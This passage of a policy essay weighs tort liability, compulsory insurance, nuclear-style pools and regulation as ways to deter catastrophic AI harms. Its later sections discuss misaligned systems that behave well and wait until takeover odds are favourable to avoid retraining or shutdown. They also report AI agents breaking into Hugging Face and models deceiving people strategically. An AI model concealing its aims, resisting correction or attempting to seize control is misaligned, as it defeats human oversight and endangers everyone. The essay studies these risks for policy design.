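An insurer that can check for the precaution makes the start-up behave almost exactly as it should. An insurer that can't check has to assume the start-up skips the precaution, and charges $19 million either way. That premium gives the start-up a good reason not to deploy a system of little value. But it also leaves the start-up with slightly less reason to be careful than it would have without insurance, because it has already spent $19 million that it could have lost in an accident. Shavell calls this weaker incentive a premium-related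 moral hazard. It is tiny here but grows with the premium's share of the firm's assets. Insurance weakens care much more when the firm could have paid for the harm itself, because the insurer then takes over losses the firm would have borne.

Legislators could instead bar anyone without enough assets from the activity. A minimum asset requirement doesn't weaken the incentives of firms that meet it, but it excludes poorer firms whose activity would be worth the risk. Shavell proves that the best requirement is always lower than the possible harm. If legislators set it slightly below the full harm, the additional firms they let in have nearly enough at stake to behave well, and some of those firms' activity is worth the risk.

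In Shavell's model, the best insurance requirement always beats the best asset requirement if insurers can observe how careful the insured are, but either may be better if they can't. The model is about individuals, some of whom can't afford the premium for a worthwhile activity. Firms can often borrow against their expected profits to pay it, so he thinks full compulsory cover makes sense for them if insurers can observe their care and the victims are outsiders. If the victims are the firm's own customers, he thinks such requirements tend to do harm, because customers already consider the danger when deciding what to buy.

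Neither requirement works for the $10 trillion harm. No company has $10 trillion, so requiring that much in assets would amount to banning frontier AI, and no insurer would sell the missing $9 trillion of cover.

### Can insurers make firms safer?

The best evidence that mandates work comes from environmental harm. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to post bonds. A bond works much like insurance, since a guarantor pays to clean up a well if the producer goes bankrupt. Small producers' environmental outcomes improved substantially and their production fell, but the rule hardly affected the firms responsible for most of the state's production.

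The Texas result fits Shavell's model, but guarantors had a lot of experience with oil wells and could afford to pay for any single well. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* tries to work out when insurers will do as well elsewhere. First, something must make firms too careless, such as a shortage of assets. Insurers must then have the means and the motive to correct this, and their efforts must outweigh the carelessness that insurance itself encourages.

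Trout finds that the most successful insurers are usually specialists or *mutuals*, which belong to the firms they insure. Insurers with few competitors also have more reason to invest in safety, because when an insurer spends money making a client safer, a rival that spent nothing can offer that client a lower premium.

Insurers have more reason to discover better precautions under strict liability, because those precautions save them money. Under negligence, an insurer can avoid paying claims by making sure its clients do what the rest of the industry does, and it has little reason to discover better precautions because courts might start requiring them.

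#### The lesson of cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff (2025) use the history of cyber insurance to argue that insurers will struggle to regulate AI. Cyber insurers have found it hard to measure how well a company protects itself, so they base premiums largely on visible facts such as its size and industry. In earlier work with Daniel Woods, Schwarcz and Wolff found that after a breach, insurers often send clients to lawyers, who discourage written reports that could help someone sue. This reduces liability but makes it harder to learn from the breach.

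Trout's defence is that cyber insurance has been profitable. The NotPetya attack of 2017 caused about $3 billion in insured losses, but cyber insurers' claims that year came to only 32.4 per cent of premiums. He attributes a sharp rise in their losses in 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic. But an insurer can make money without making anyone safer, by charging similar companies the same premium and excluding the worst losses. Most cyber policies have low limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe, and Trout concedes that industry-wide profits are weak evidence of whether insurers can tell a careful client from a careless one.

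His better reply is that insurers can demand precautions they can't price. Many cyber insurers won't cover a company unless its staff log in with a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone. Even crude premiums can discourage firms from doing too much of something dangerous. In the last column of the start-up's table, for example, a developer whose premium depended on its number of users would have a reason to deploy less widely, but not to test more carefully. To encourage better tests, the insurer would need to know which ones work, and nobody knows that for misalignment.

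Insurers are worst at pricing dangers they haven't thought of. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American commercial policies usually covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. Insurers already know that AI could cause a catastrophe, so they are unlikely to cover that risk for free, but they may refuse to cover it at all.

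#### A mandate for a few developers

In 2025, Trout asked whether $20 billion of damages, roughly the most that any company could insure, would bankrupt an AI developer. He concluded that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay but that many start-ups probably couldn't. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Both have since grown so much that the answer is clearer. Anthropic's estimated $236 billion in cash, for example, would cover the damages more than 11 times over.

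Trout therefore concluded, to his own surprise, that a shortage of assets was not the best reason to require AI developers to buy insurance. But this conclusion depends on the $20 billion figure. No developer has enough assets to pay for a $10 trillion harm, and insurers can't make up the difference.

His stronger reasons concern competition and psychology. Developers are racing for market share, and their founders tend to be optimists. Each developer pays the full cost of its safety research but shares the benefits with rivals. A serious accident at one company would also damage the others' reputations. A single insurer covering several developers could pay for research that helps all of them and would have no stake in winning the race.

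Trout would require only the leading developers to insure, for at least $2 billion each, against specified catastrophes. Policies could not exclude attacks on infrastructure or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. Developers could not use *captives*, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. He hopes they would form a mutual, and if they didn't, the government would force commercial insurers to create a pool. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could benefit from wider use of AI insurance, though he says it didn't fund the research.)

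Insurers told him that a few hundred million dollars of cover might cost between 6 and 10 per cent of the limit. At 10 per cent, a $2 billion policy would cost the hypothetical developer $200 million, which it could easily afford. But the insurer's expected payment for the 1-in-1,000 disaster is only $2 million, and halving the risk would reduce that by $1 million. Almost all of the premium would cover smaller accidents, uncertainty and the insurer's costs.

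The case for the mandate therefore depends on smaller accidents having the same causes as disasters. Trout expects the two to be related, so that reducing one reduces the other. If he is right, a $2 billion policy could make a $10 trillion disaster less likely. But if developers can train away small failures without reducing the larger danger, the insurer would reward them for doing so.

### What insurers will sell to AI companies

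In 2025, very few insurance policies mentioned AI. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, brokers generally thought existing policies would cover the problems seen so far, such as chatbots that make things up or reproduce copyrighted text. Courts usually interpret ambiguous policies in the customer's favour, so insurers that didn't want to cover AI had to exclude it explicitly. More began to do this as losses rose. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, prepared generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026.

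Specialist AI insurance exists, but it covers failures more ordinary than catastrophes. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from chatbot errors. Standard policies almost always exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for any one claim.

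The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of its sources said the amount was much lower. A year later, Anthropic warned investors about the insurance industry's capacity, so this may still be a problem.

| Amount | What it represents | Deaths covered at $10 million each | Share of a $10 trillion harm |
|---|---|---|---|
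| $300 million | Highest reported cover for OpenAI in 2025 | 30 | 0.003% |
| $10 billion | Weil's estimate of the largest existing policies | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| $20 billion | Trout's estimate of the most one company can insure | 2,000 | 0.2% |
| $1 trillion | Weil's figure in his 2024 paper | 100,000 | 10% |
| $1.1 trillion | Surplus of all US property and casualty insurers in 2023 | 110,000 | 11% |

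Weil's two figures differ by a factor of 100. The lower one is close to the coverage insurers sell to the largest companies, though far more than any AI developer is known to have. The higher one is close to the entire surplus of American property and casualty insurers, which also has to cover claims from the country's homes, cars and businesses, so private insurers could not commit all of it to one AI company. A trillion dollars is a plausible limit only if most of the money comes from the developer.

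### How the United States insures nuclear power

Nuclear power posed a similar problem in the 1950s, when utilities were reluctant to build reactors because they couldn't buy affordable insurance against a serious accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private investment by capping liability. The act initially limited what victims of an accident could claim to $560 million, with $60 million from private insurers and $500 million from the federal government. Congress later replaced most of the government's contribution with money from the industry.

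The owner of a large reactor must buy as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell, under the statute reproduced by OpenJurist. That amount rose from $450 million to $500 million in January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. Its policy covers injuries, property damage and some environmental clean-up, but the $500 million is a lifetime limit for each site, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance*. Sites with one reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports, or roughly 0.2 per cent of the limit.

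If an accident costs more than $500 million, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally. Each owes up to about $158 million per reactor, and the system covers 95 reactors, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). These payments are called *retrospective premiums* because owners pay them only after an accident. Owners can pay in annual instalments of about $25 million per reactor, so victims might wait more than six years for all the money. If that isn't enough, each owner owes a surcharge of up to 5 per cent.

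| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | $0.5 billion |
| Retrospective premiums (95 × $158 million) | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge (95 × $7.9 million) | $0.75 billion |
| Total | $16.3 billion |

Under the US Price-Anderson Act, once the nuclear industry has paid, Congress must consider whether victims need more help, but the Act doesn't fix an amount. The uncovered losses could be large. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster, including dismantling the plant, at more than 20 trillion yen, or well over $100 billion. Japanese law doesn't cap a nuclear operator's liability, but the operator couldn't pay and the state had to keep it in business.

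The American system also concentrates liability on the reactor's owner, whose insurance covers any company liable for an accident, such as the manufacturer of a faulty valve. Victims can still sue those other companies, whereas in many countries they can sue only the operator. Because one policy covers every company, insurers can commit all their money to it instead of holding some back for each supplier. After an accident that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares extraordinary, owners give up most of their defences, which makes their liability close to strict.

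#### Why careless owners pay so little more

Retrospective premiums are better at compensating victims than at deterring carelessness. Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage. The site's insurance pays $0.5 billion, leaving $9.5 billion, or $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. The owner responsible for the accident pays the same $100 million per reactor as every other owner.

Reactor owners have other reasons to be careful. An accident can destroy an expensive reactor, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a dangerous one. Owners also have a reason to watch each other. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and share good practice. When its warnings about one utility were ignored, the institute took them to the utility's board and the commission, and the utility's chief executive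 and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

American Nuclear Insurers has engineers inspect each site and charges more for riskier ones. Its ratings agree fairly well with the regulator's reports. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 1981 study of nuclear premiums calculated that insurers expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. The latest government estimate was once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer. But premiums also include expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty, so the insurers' estimate may reflect caution as much as accuracy.

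The pool is untested because no American accident has cost enough to require retrospective premiums. A federal agency also licenses and inspects every plant, so it is hard to say how much of the industry's safety record is due to insurers.

### A nuclear model for AI

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes copying much of this system. Developers of frontier models would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Nobody else would be liable for these events, and developers would have to insure their liability. Including near misses would give insurers a reason to study them before a disaster happens. A government scheme would cover losses that private insurers couldn't.

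Trout defends the cap by arguing that a bankrupt firm can't pay more than it owns. If legislators set the cap well above the developer's assets and require insurance up to that level, the developer has more at stake than before. He adds that a cap much above, for example, $200 billion probably wouldn't make developers more careful and would only make them do less.

A $200 billion cap made more sense in 2024, when it exceeded most estimates of the leading start-ups' value. The cap would now protect most of the hypothetical developer's $1 trillion. The developer's expected liability for the disaster would fall from $1 billion to $0.2 billion, and halving the risk would save it only $0.1 billion. The developer would also have no reason to reduce damage above the cap, so the containment measure described earlier would still save it nothing.

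The cap would matter less if courts could never collect the whole $1 trillion, and Anthropic's estimated $236 billion in cash is only a little more than the cap. In that case, the system's main benefit would be paying victims faster rather than deterring the developer.

Trout's claim that more liability would not produce more care also depends on which precautions are available. The developer would take the $3 billion precaution if it had $6 trillion at stake. Nobody could pay that much, so he may be right in practice, though for a different reason. If higher liability only made developers do less, that could still be good when a system isn't worth its risk.

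Raising $200 billion would also require more than private insurance. Suppose five developers each promised to contribute $36 billion after a disaster, and insurers provided the other $20 billion. If the developer responsible paid only its equal share, it would lose $36 billion instead of $1 trillion. Legislators could avoid this by making the responsible developer pay until its assets ran out, and only then requiring its rivals to contribute. Developers would still have a reason to check on each other, and none would pay less for a disaster it caused.

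However, rivals may be poor inspectors of one another. Most American utilities had local monopolies when they formed their institute, so they could share safety information without losing customers. AI developers would have to show their competitors how they test and train their models. Each developer would also have little to gain from inspecting the others. If one rival had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster, halving that chance would save each of the others an expected $18 million.

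### Keeping assets away from victims

A firm can respond to greater liability by holding fewer assets. The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990) that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20 per cent between 1967 and 1980. They looked at industries that exposed workers to dangers such as carcinogens, where victims often sue decades later. By then, a small company that did the dangerous work can have paid out its profits and have almost nothing left. The exact figure is less certain than the incentive, because other changes could have encouraged small companies over the same period.

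Courts often tolerate splitting a business into thinly insured companies. In 1966, New York's highest court heard the case of a pedestrian hit by a taxi. The taxi's owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with one or two cabs and the minimum $10,000 of insurance per cab. The court held that splitting up the business and insuring it so lightly was not enough to make him pay personally.

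An AI developer could try something similar by putting its riskiest model in a separate company, but it would have trouble moving the computers, staff and customers that make the model valuable. Renting computers is easier. Victims can collect only what a developer owns, so renting leaves them less to collect, even if the developer does it for ordinary business reasons. In 2025, it was unclear whether Elon Musk's company xAI owned or rented the 200,000 chips in its Colossus supercomputer, which were worth roughly $4 billion.

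#### Borrowing to protect the owners

A firm can also keep its assets but pledge them to a lender, who is paid from them in bankruptcy before victims get anything. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Yeon-Koo Che and Kathryn Spier, 2008) analyses the result.

Suppose a firm has $100 million in assets and a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident that would cost far more. The firm borrows $60 million and pays it to its owners. To keep the example simple, interest covers only the lender's risk of losing money.

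| | No borrowing | Lender paid before victims | Victims paid before lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners receive now | Nothing | $60 million | $60 million |
| Firm owes the lender | Nothing | $60 million | $66.7 million |
| Owners keep if there is no accident | $100 million | $40 million | $33.3 million |
| Victims receive after an accident | $100 million | $40 million | $100 million |
| Owners' expected total | $90 million | $96 million | $90 million |

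When the lender gets paid first, borrowing makes the owners $6 million richer at the victims' expense. It also leaves the owners with only $40 million to lose in an accident, so they have less reason to prevent one.

Putting victims first removes the profit from borrowing, but the owners then take less care than if they had borrowed the same amount and the lender came first. The lender now loses everything after an accident, so it demands $66.7 million if there isn't one, which leaves the owners with only $33.3 million to protect. Che and Spier propose letting lenders come first only up to a limit, with any debt above it ranking behind the victims. The firm can then still borrow cheaply but can't pledge everything it has.

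Legislators could go further and make lenders liable for the harm. Shavell concludes that this works much like compulsory insurance. A lender that can observe the firm's precautions will insist on good ones. If it can't observe them, it will charge more interest, which leaves the firm with less to lose. In 1990 a US federal appeals court ruled that a lender with enough influence over a borrower could be liable for the borrower's hazardous waste. Banks objected, and in 1996 Congress protected lenders that don't take part in managing the borrower's business.

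### Parents, shareholders and executives

If a subsidiary can't pay for the harm it causes, its parent company normally loses only what it invested. In 1998, the US Supreme Court confirmed that a parent isn't liable for a subsidiary's pollution just because it owns the subsidiary, but can be liable if it ran the polluting plant itself. A statute could make parent companies of AI developers liable in every case. Parent companies are well placed to demand precautions because they can inspect the subsidiary and replace its managers.

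This would help most with small subsidiaries of rich companies. It would not persuade the hypothetical developer to take the $3 billion precaution, because even a parent as valuable as Apple would have less than the necessary $6 trillion at stake.

Shareholders together have more money than any company. The law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991) that shareholders should pay any damages a corporation can't, in proportion to their holdings. California had a similar rule for corporate debts until 1931. If shareholders could pay the $9 trillion that the hypothetical developer couldn't, halving the risk would save them and the company $5 billion in expected damages, so they would want the company to take the $3 billion precaution.

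But an investor with $10,000 in the developer's shares would owe another $90,000 after the disaster, and many investors couldn't pay. Joseph Grundfest, a law professor and former securities regulator, objected in 1992 that shares would end up with people whom courts couldn't reach, such as foreign investors, because they could ignore the liability and would therefore pay more for the shares. A smaller liability would be easier to collect. If shareholders owed at most an extra amount equal to the value of their shares, as shareholders in many American banks once did, the hypothetical developer and its investors would have $2 trillion at stake. That would double their expected liability to $2 billion, which is still too little to justify spending $3 billion on the precaution.

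Executives can't pay for a catastrophe, but they choose the precautions and spend mostly other people's money on them. Suppose an executive would lose a personal fortune of $1 billion if the disaster happened. Halving the risk from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent is then worth $500,000 to her. Suppose also that the precaution would make the company $2.5 billion worse off. If she owns 0.01 per cent of the company, her share of the cost is $250,000, and it is in her financial interest to approve the precaution. If she owns 1 per cent, her share is $25 million, and it is in her interest to refuse. Personal liability therefore influences a hired manager more than a founder with a large stake.

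Companies usually agree to pay their executives' legal costs and damages, and buy insurance for claims against the executives. A law meant to change executives' decisions would have to restrict both. Shavell points out that banning insurance can make people more careful if they dislike risk, even when they couldn't pay for all the harm, and the law already forbids insurance against criminal fines. But executives with their whole fortunes at stake might also refuse to release systems that were worth the risk, or leave the job to someone with fewer assets.

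## Harms that leave no court or give no warning

An AI system that killed everyone would leave nobody to sue, pay damages or hear the case. A worldwide collapse that left survivors without courts would also make lawsuits impossible. Higher damages or a stricter standard of fault wouldn't help, because no court could enforce them. On AXRP, Filan called this the obvious difficulty with liability: "It's too late to sue." Only payments or restrictions that take effect beforehand can deter such harms.

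Weil agrees, so he wants to make developers pay after near misses, while courts still exist. Most of the other tools address harms that would bankrupt the developer, but not harms that would end the courts.

| Tool | If the harm bankrupts the developer | If the harm leaves no courts |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Developer loses everything it owns | No effect |
| Negligence | Due care can save the developer up to $1 billion in expected liability | Due care saves nothing, because a careless developer wouldn't pay either |
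| Broad foreseeability | Victims win more often | No effect |
| Liability for shareholders, lenders and executives | Puts their money at stake too | No effect |
| Minimum assets | Developer has more to lose | Keeps poorer firms out but doesn't make the others more careful |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer charges for the claims it might pay | Insurer charges nothing for this risk |
| Near-miss damages | Developer pays after an earlier, smaller accident | The same |

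Insurance alone would not make a developer pay for the risk of human extinction, even though the developer pays its premium in advance. An insurer bases the premium on the claims it expects to pay, and nobody would file a claim after extinction. In Weil's example of a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the expected harm is $80 billion, but the fair premium for that risk is zero. An insurer would charge for it only if the policy covered near-miss damages and the insurer thought a near miss was possible.

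The objection that no court would be left to enforce liability applies in full only to extinction or a worldwide collapse. If a disaster destroyed one country's legal system, courts in other countries could still seize any assets the developer held in those countries.

### Would a catastrophe give warning?

Hanson expects near misses to far outnumber disasters, because so many things must go wrong at once for an AI system to kill everyone. *Foom Liability* gives no numbers, but a simple calculation shows that this depends on how likely each condition is. Suppose a disaster requires eight independent conditions. If each has a 50 per cent chance, all eight occur in 1 case out of 256 and exactly seven occur in 8, so the closest misses outnumber disasters by eight to one. If each has a 90 per cent chance, all eight occur in 43 per cent of cases and exactly seven in 38 per cent, so disasters are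 slightly more common than the closest misses.

The conditions may not be independent either. A system capable enough to seize control might also be able to recognise when an attempt would fail, and wait. It would have reason to behave well in the meantime, since its developer would retrain it or shut it down if it revealed its aims. Such a system would make few failed attempts, perhaps none.

Weil replied on AXRP that waiting is also risky for the system. Further training might change its goals, so it might act early even if it would probably fail. Other systems might be as short-sighted as the one that ran the clinical trial, and have no reason to wait.

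Whether near-miss damages work therefore depends on how poor the odds are when a system acts. The following calculation does not come from published work. Suppose a misaligned system waits until its chance of success reaches *s* and then acts once. There will be (1 − *s*)/*s* failed attempts for every disaster. If each failed attempt injures someone who can sue, the chance of a near miss is

*r* = *p*(*x*)(1 − *s*)/*s*.

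Near-miss damages can make up the missing liability only if *r* × *y* is at least *p*(*x*)(*h* − *y*). Substituting for *r* gives

*s* ≤ *y*/*h*.

The hypothetical developer could pay a tenth of the $10 trillion harm, so its system would have to act when its chance of success was 10 per cent or less.

| Chance of success when the system acts | Failed attempts per disaster | Chance of a near miss | Expected near-miss damages (of $9 billion needed) |
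|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9.9% | $9 billion |
| 10% | 9 | 0.9% | $9 billion |
| 50% | 1 | 0.1% | $1 billion |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.011% | $0.11 billion |

The condition is much harder to meet for extinction. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80,000 trillion, so a system would have to try to kill everyone with only about a 1 in 80,000 chance of success. A system that would try at such low odds seems unlikely to be the one that succeeds.

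A near miss could be a failed takeover, but it could also be an accident in which a misaligned system hurts people while doing an ordinary task. Each such accident would give a court another chance to make the developer pay damages. Weil adds that a developer can't be sure exactly which system it will end up with. Even if one system would give no warning, a slightly different one might, so the developer still has a reason to be careful. This helps if the same precautions make both systems safer, but not if the developer can fix the system that would give warning and leave the other as it is.

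Weil concedes that he doesn't know how often catastrophes would come with near misses. He told AXRP that if some kinds came without them, developers would have too little reason to prevent those catastrophes, and governments would need other policies.

#### What recent misbehaviour suggests

The break-in at Hugging Face fits Hanson's prediction, because OpenAI's agents didn't wait until they could get away with it. None of the other losses of control that California describes in its complaint caused a catastrophe either. This is decent evidence that warnings would come before a catastrophe in which a system pursues a narrow task too aggressively, such as by disabling a hospital network to get the data.

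The number of incidents is much weaker evidence about a system with long-term aims. Developers notice the systems that slip up, but they can't tell from the number of incidents how many others are behaving well for the wrong reasons. Ramakrishnan cites a 2024 experiment in which models acting as assistants at a simulated company deceived people strategically, though nobody had told them to or put them under pressure. If models keep getting better at concealing their objectives, a risk Anthropic has warned investors about, later systems could produce fewer visible failures without being any safer.

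Misbehaviour after release has led to another kind of lawsuit. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged him and that the company had rushed it to market over the objections of safety researchers. Compensation can deter harms like this. But a chatbot agreeing too readily with a distressed user is little evidence of whether a system would try to seize control, so courts would have no good reason to add damages for extinction risk in this case.

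A near miss also doesn't always produce a plaintiff. If a terrorist nearly succeeds in making a biological weapon with an AI system's help, perhaps nobody gets hurt and nobody can sue for damages.

### Other harms that liability misses

Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, lists several problems that remain even if there are plenty of near misses.

Some harms come from competition between AI developers. Suppose Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it and nearly catch up with OpenAI, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that hurts people. Meta's decision contributed to the injuries, but Weil thinks no court could plausibly hold it liable for them. He would consider directly regulating the publication of models and exempting developers from antitrust law so that they could agree to slow down.

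Competition also discourages safety research, because rivals can use the results without paying for them. Suppose five developers each pose $10 billion in expected harm, and an $8 billion research project would halve the risk for all of them, preventing $25 billion in expected harm overall. Even if liability made every developer pay in full for its own risk, the one that did the research would save only $5 billion, so none of them would do it alone. Weil suggests prizes, subsidies and philanthropy for such research.

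Other harms are too diffuse for a lawsuit. If AI-written lies swing an election, millions of people may be worse off, but none of them has a broken leg or a damaged house to show a court. Strict liability wouldn't change this, because it removes the need to prove fault but still requires proof of an injury.

Strict rules in one country could also push AI development into another, leaving victims with no local assets to seize. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments, but admits this may not be feasible between the United States and China.

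Governments are harder still to deter. The United States lets people sue over federal employees' negligence, except when the employee was making a choice about public policy. That exception would probably protect many decisions about military or intelligence uses of AI. Waiving the immunity might not change much, because officials don't pay the damages themselves and care more about politics. If governments took over the leading AI companies, liability would lose most of its deterrent effect. Weil thinks governments' use of AI may call for a different approach, such as designing systems to refuse illegal orders.

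Weil also doubts that liability can stop hackers who work for a foreign state. Even a developer that would face enormous damages if its model were stolen may be unable to keep them out. In this case, he would support some security rules, along with direct government help.

### Acting before the harm

#### Court orders

An *injunction*, a court order to do something or stop doing it, can take effect before anyone gets hurt. LASST and California both want injunctions against OpenAI. A court can grant one without putting a dollar value on extinction, and the developer can't avoid it by having too little money.

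Courts can also order a company to pay for protection. According to *Litigating Catastrophe*, an article in the California Law Review, San Francisco and Oakland sued five large oil companies over rising seas and asked courts to make the companies pay for seawalls and for raising low-lying buildings. A similar order might make AI developers pay to secure power grids against AI-assisted attacks.

The main obstacle is that courts want evidence that harm is likely. Environmental groups had won limits on the navy's use of sonar off California to protect whales, but the US Supreme Court lifted them in 2008. It held that a plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths is hard to call likely, though its expected harm is $10 billion. In 2010, a federal appeals court rejected a lawsuit against the Large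 Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, by people who feared that it might destroy the Earth. The court considered the danger speculative.

Injunctions are therefore more promising after an incident such as the Hugging Face break-in, when a court can see that something similar might happen again. This means that injunctions also depend on there being a warning.

#### A charge on the estimated risk

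A government could charge developers for risk when they deploy a system. If it charged the hypothetical developer for its $9 billion of missing liability, halving the risk would save the developer $4.5 billion on the charge and $0.5 billion in expected liability, so it would take the $3 billion precaution. The charge doesn't require a near miss or a court that survives the disaster. For a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, it would be $80 billion, which the developer could pay. If the chance were above 1 in 80,000, the charge would exceed everything the developer owns, and it couldn't deploy the system.

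Weil, who used to campaign for a carbon tax, told AXRP that a similar tax wouldn't work well for AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so a government knows what to tax. Two AI systems of the same size can pose very different risks, so a tax on size would charge careful and careless developers the same amount. Weil wants a "misalignment tax" instead, and thinks liability comes closest to one. He says that if officials could measure each system's risk before deployment, they might as well decide whether to allow it.

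This is a good argument against a tax where near misses are likely, because a jury can learn something from the accident. Where near misses are unlikely, no jury sees the case, and a rough charge is better than none. If officials estimated only half of the true risk, the developer would save $2.75 billion in charges by halving the risk. It would skip the $3 billion precaution but take an equally effective one that cost $2.5 billion, which it would never do under today's law.

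#### Damages for the risk itself

Legislators could let people sue a developer for endangering them, even if no harm resulted. If a life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-million chance of death comes to $10 in damages per person. Nobody would sue alone over $10, so a government or a very large group of plaintiffs would have to bring the case.

American federal courts would probably refuse to hear a lawsuit over AI risk that hasn't yet caused harm. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled on a lawsuit against TransUnion, a credit agency that had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists. People whose reports it had sent to businesses could claim damages, but another 6,332 could not, because the risk that a business might one day see the error wasn't enough. State courts follow their own rules, and some make polluters pay for medical check-ups for people who were exposed to toxic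 chemicals but aren't yet ill. A court can measure the cost of a check-up, but to award damages for AI risk, it would need the same estimate that a government would need to set a charge, and a charge would avoid the cost of a lawsuit.

#### Safety rules

A rule could require the $3 billion precaution. Skipping it leaves the developer $2.5 billion better off, so if inspectors had an even chance of catching a violation, any fine above $5 billion would make the developer comply. The fine depends on the cost of the precaution, not the size of the disaster, so the developer can afford it even if the disaster would be extinction.

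But the regulator has to know what to require. Weil says no set of rules could make arbitrarily capable AI safe, short of a worldwide ban on models above some level of ability. Ramakrishnan wants a less ambitious rule, a duty to investigate risks, which regulators could enforce before anyone knew how to align a model.

### Four criteria for choosing liability or regulation

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares the two approaches on four criteria: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

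Liability works better when firms know more than officials about the danger and how to reduce it. AI developers have most of the expertise, which favours liability, though less so for catastrophes, which nobody understands well. Developers' advantage could also shrink if the law gave inspectors access to their models and test results. Ramakrishnan thinks learning about the risks may be the most urgent task, and liability can make developers reluctant to look for them.

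The *ability to pay* criterion favours regulation once the harm exceeds the developer's assets. It makes little difference for harms of a few billion dollars, which the leading developers can pay for.

A developer can escape a lawsuit when victims can't trace the harm to it. Hugging Face didn't know whose models had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a more ordinary case, in which a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank login and the victim never learns that AI was involved. If an AI system killed everyone, no one would be left to sue its developer. The chance of escaping a lawsuit is therefore a reason to prefer regulation for the largest harms and for many small ones, and to prefer liability mainly for accidents that victims can easily trace.

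*Administrative cost.* A court examines a firm's conduct only after an accident, while a regulator has to inspect firms that may never cause one. Shavell (2011) concludes in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that negligence is therefore inherently cheaper to enforce. If each deployment had a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing an accident, a court would examine about one deployment in a thousand, and an inspector would examine them all. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, and even a $100 million inspection would cost 1 per cent of the expected harm from the hypothetical developer.

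For catastrophes, the case for regulation therefore rests on developers' inability to pay and their chance of escaping a lawsuit. The extra cost of inspections is too small to matter, and regulators' lack of knowledge is a much better reason for caution. An earlier draft, Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), similarly concludes that the law should directly constrain serious hazards to health and the environment.

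In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell finds that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. Regulators know too little to set the right rule for every firm, and under liability alone, firms that can't pay or might escape a lawsuit take too little care. Regulation can require precautions that officials are confident will help, while liability gives developers a reason to add others that only they know would help.

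### Should liability lead or fill the gaps?

Weil and his critics agree that AI needs both liability and regulation, but disagree about which should be primary. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see tort law as secondary, but they think it has some advantages over regulation. A court can judge a new technology case by case, while a regulator may struggle to keep its rules up to date. Companies would also find it harder to influence courts in 50 states than a single agency.

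They worry that liability favors overconfident companies. If every company weighs its expected damages before releasing a model, those that go ahead will tend to be the ones that think their models are safest, whether or not they are right. Minimum safety rules would apply to those companies regardless of what they believed. Weil's alternative is compulsory insurance, which helps with accidents that insurers can cover but not with extinction.

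Weil would rely mainly on liability. He expects regulators to make some rules too strict and others too lax, because they have to guess at both the danger and the cost of reducing it. He also argues that developers who expect to pay for harm will probably take any clearly worthwhile precaution without a rule. This argument fails for the hypothetical developer, which refuses the $3 billion precaution because some of its liability is missing. It would accept if near-miss damages made up the difference, so Weil's argument depends on how likely a near miss is.

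He also rejects the American system for nuclear power as a model. Regulators know how to make a reactor safe, he says, so the law can cap its owner's liability. Since nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe, he wants developers and their insurers to bear the full risk. This is a sound objection to a cap, but not to safety rules without one. The lack of proven safety methods is also a reason not to let each developer decide when to deploy.

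Ramakrishnan's view has changed with the technology. In September 2024, a few months after the joint article, he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. He thought strict regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet emerged. By 2026 he thought these capabilities were emerging, and that relying mainly on penalties after the fact would become increasingly untenable.

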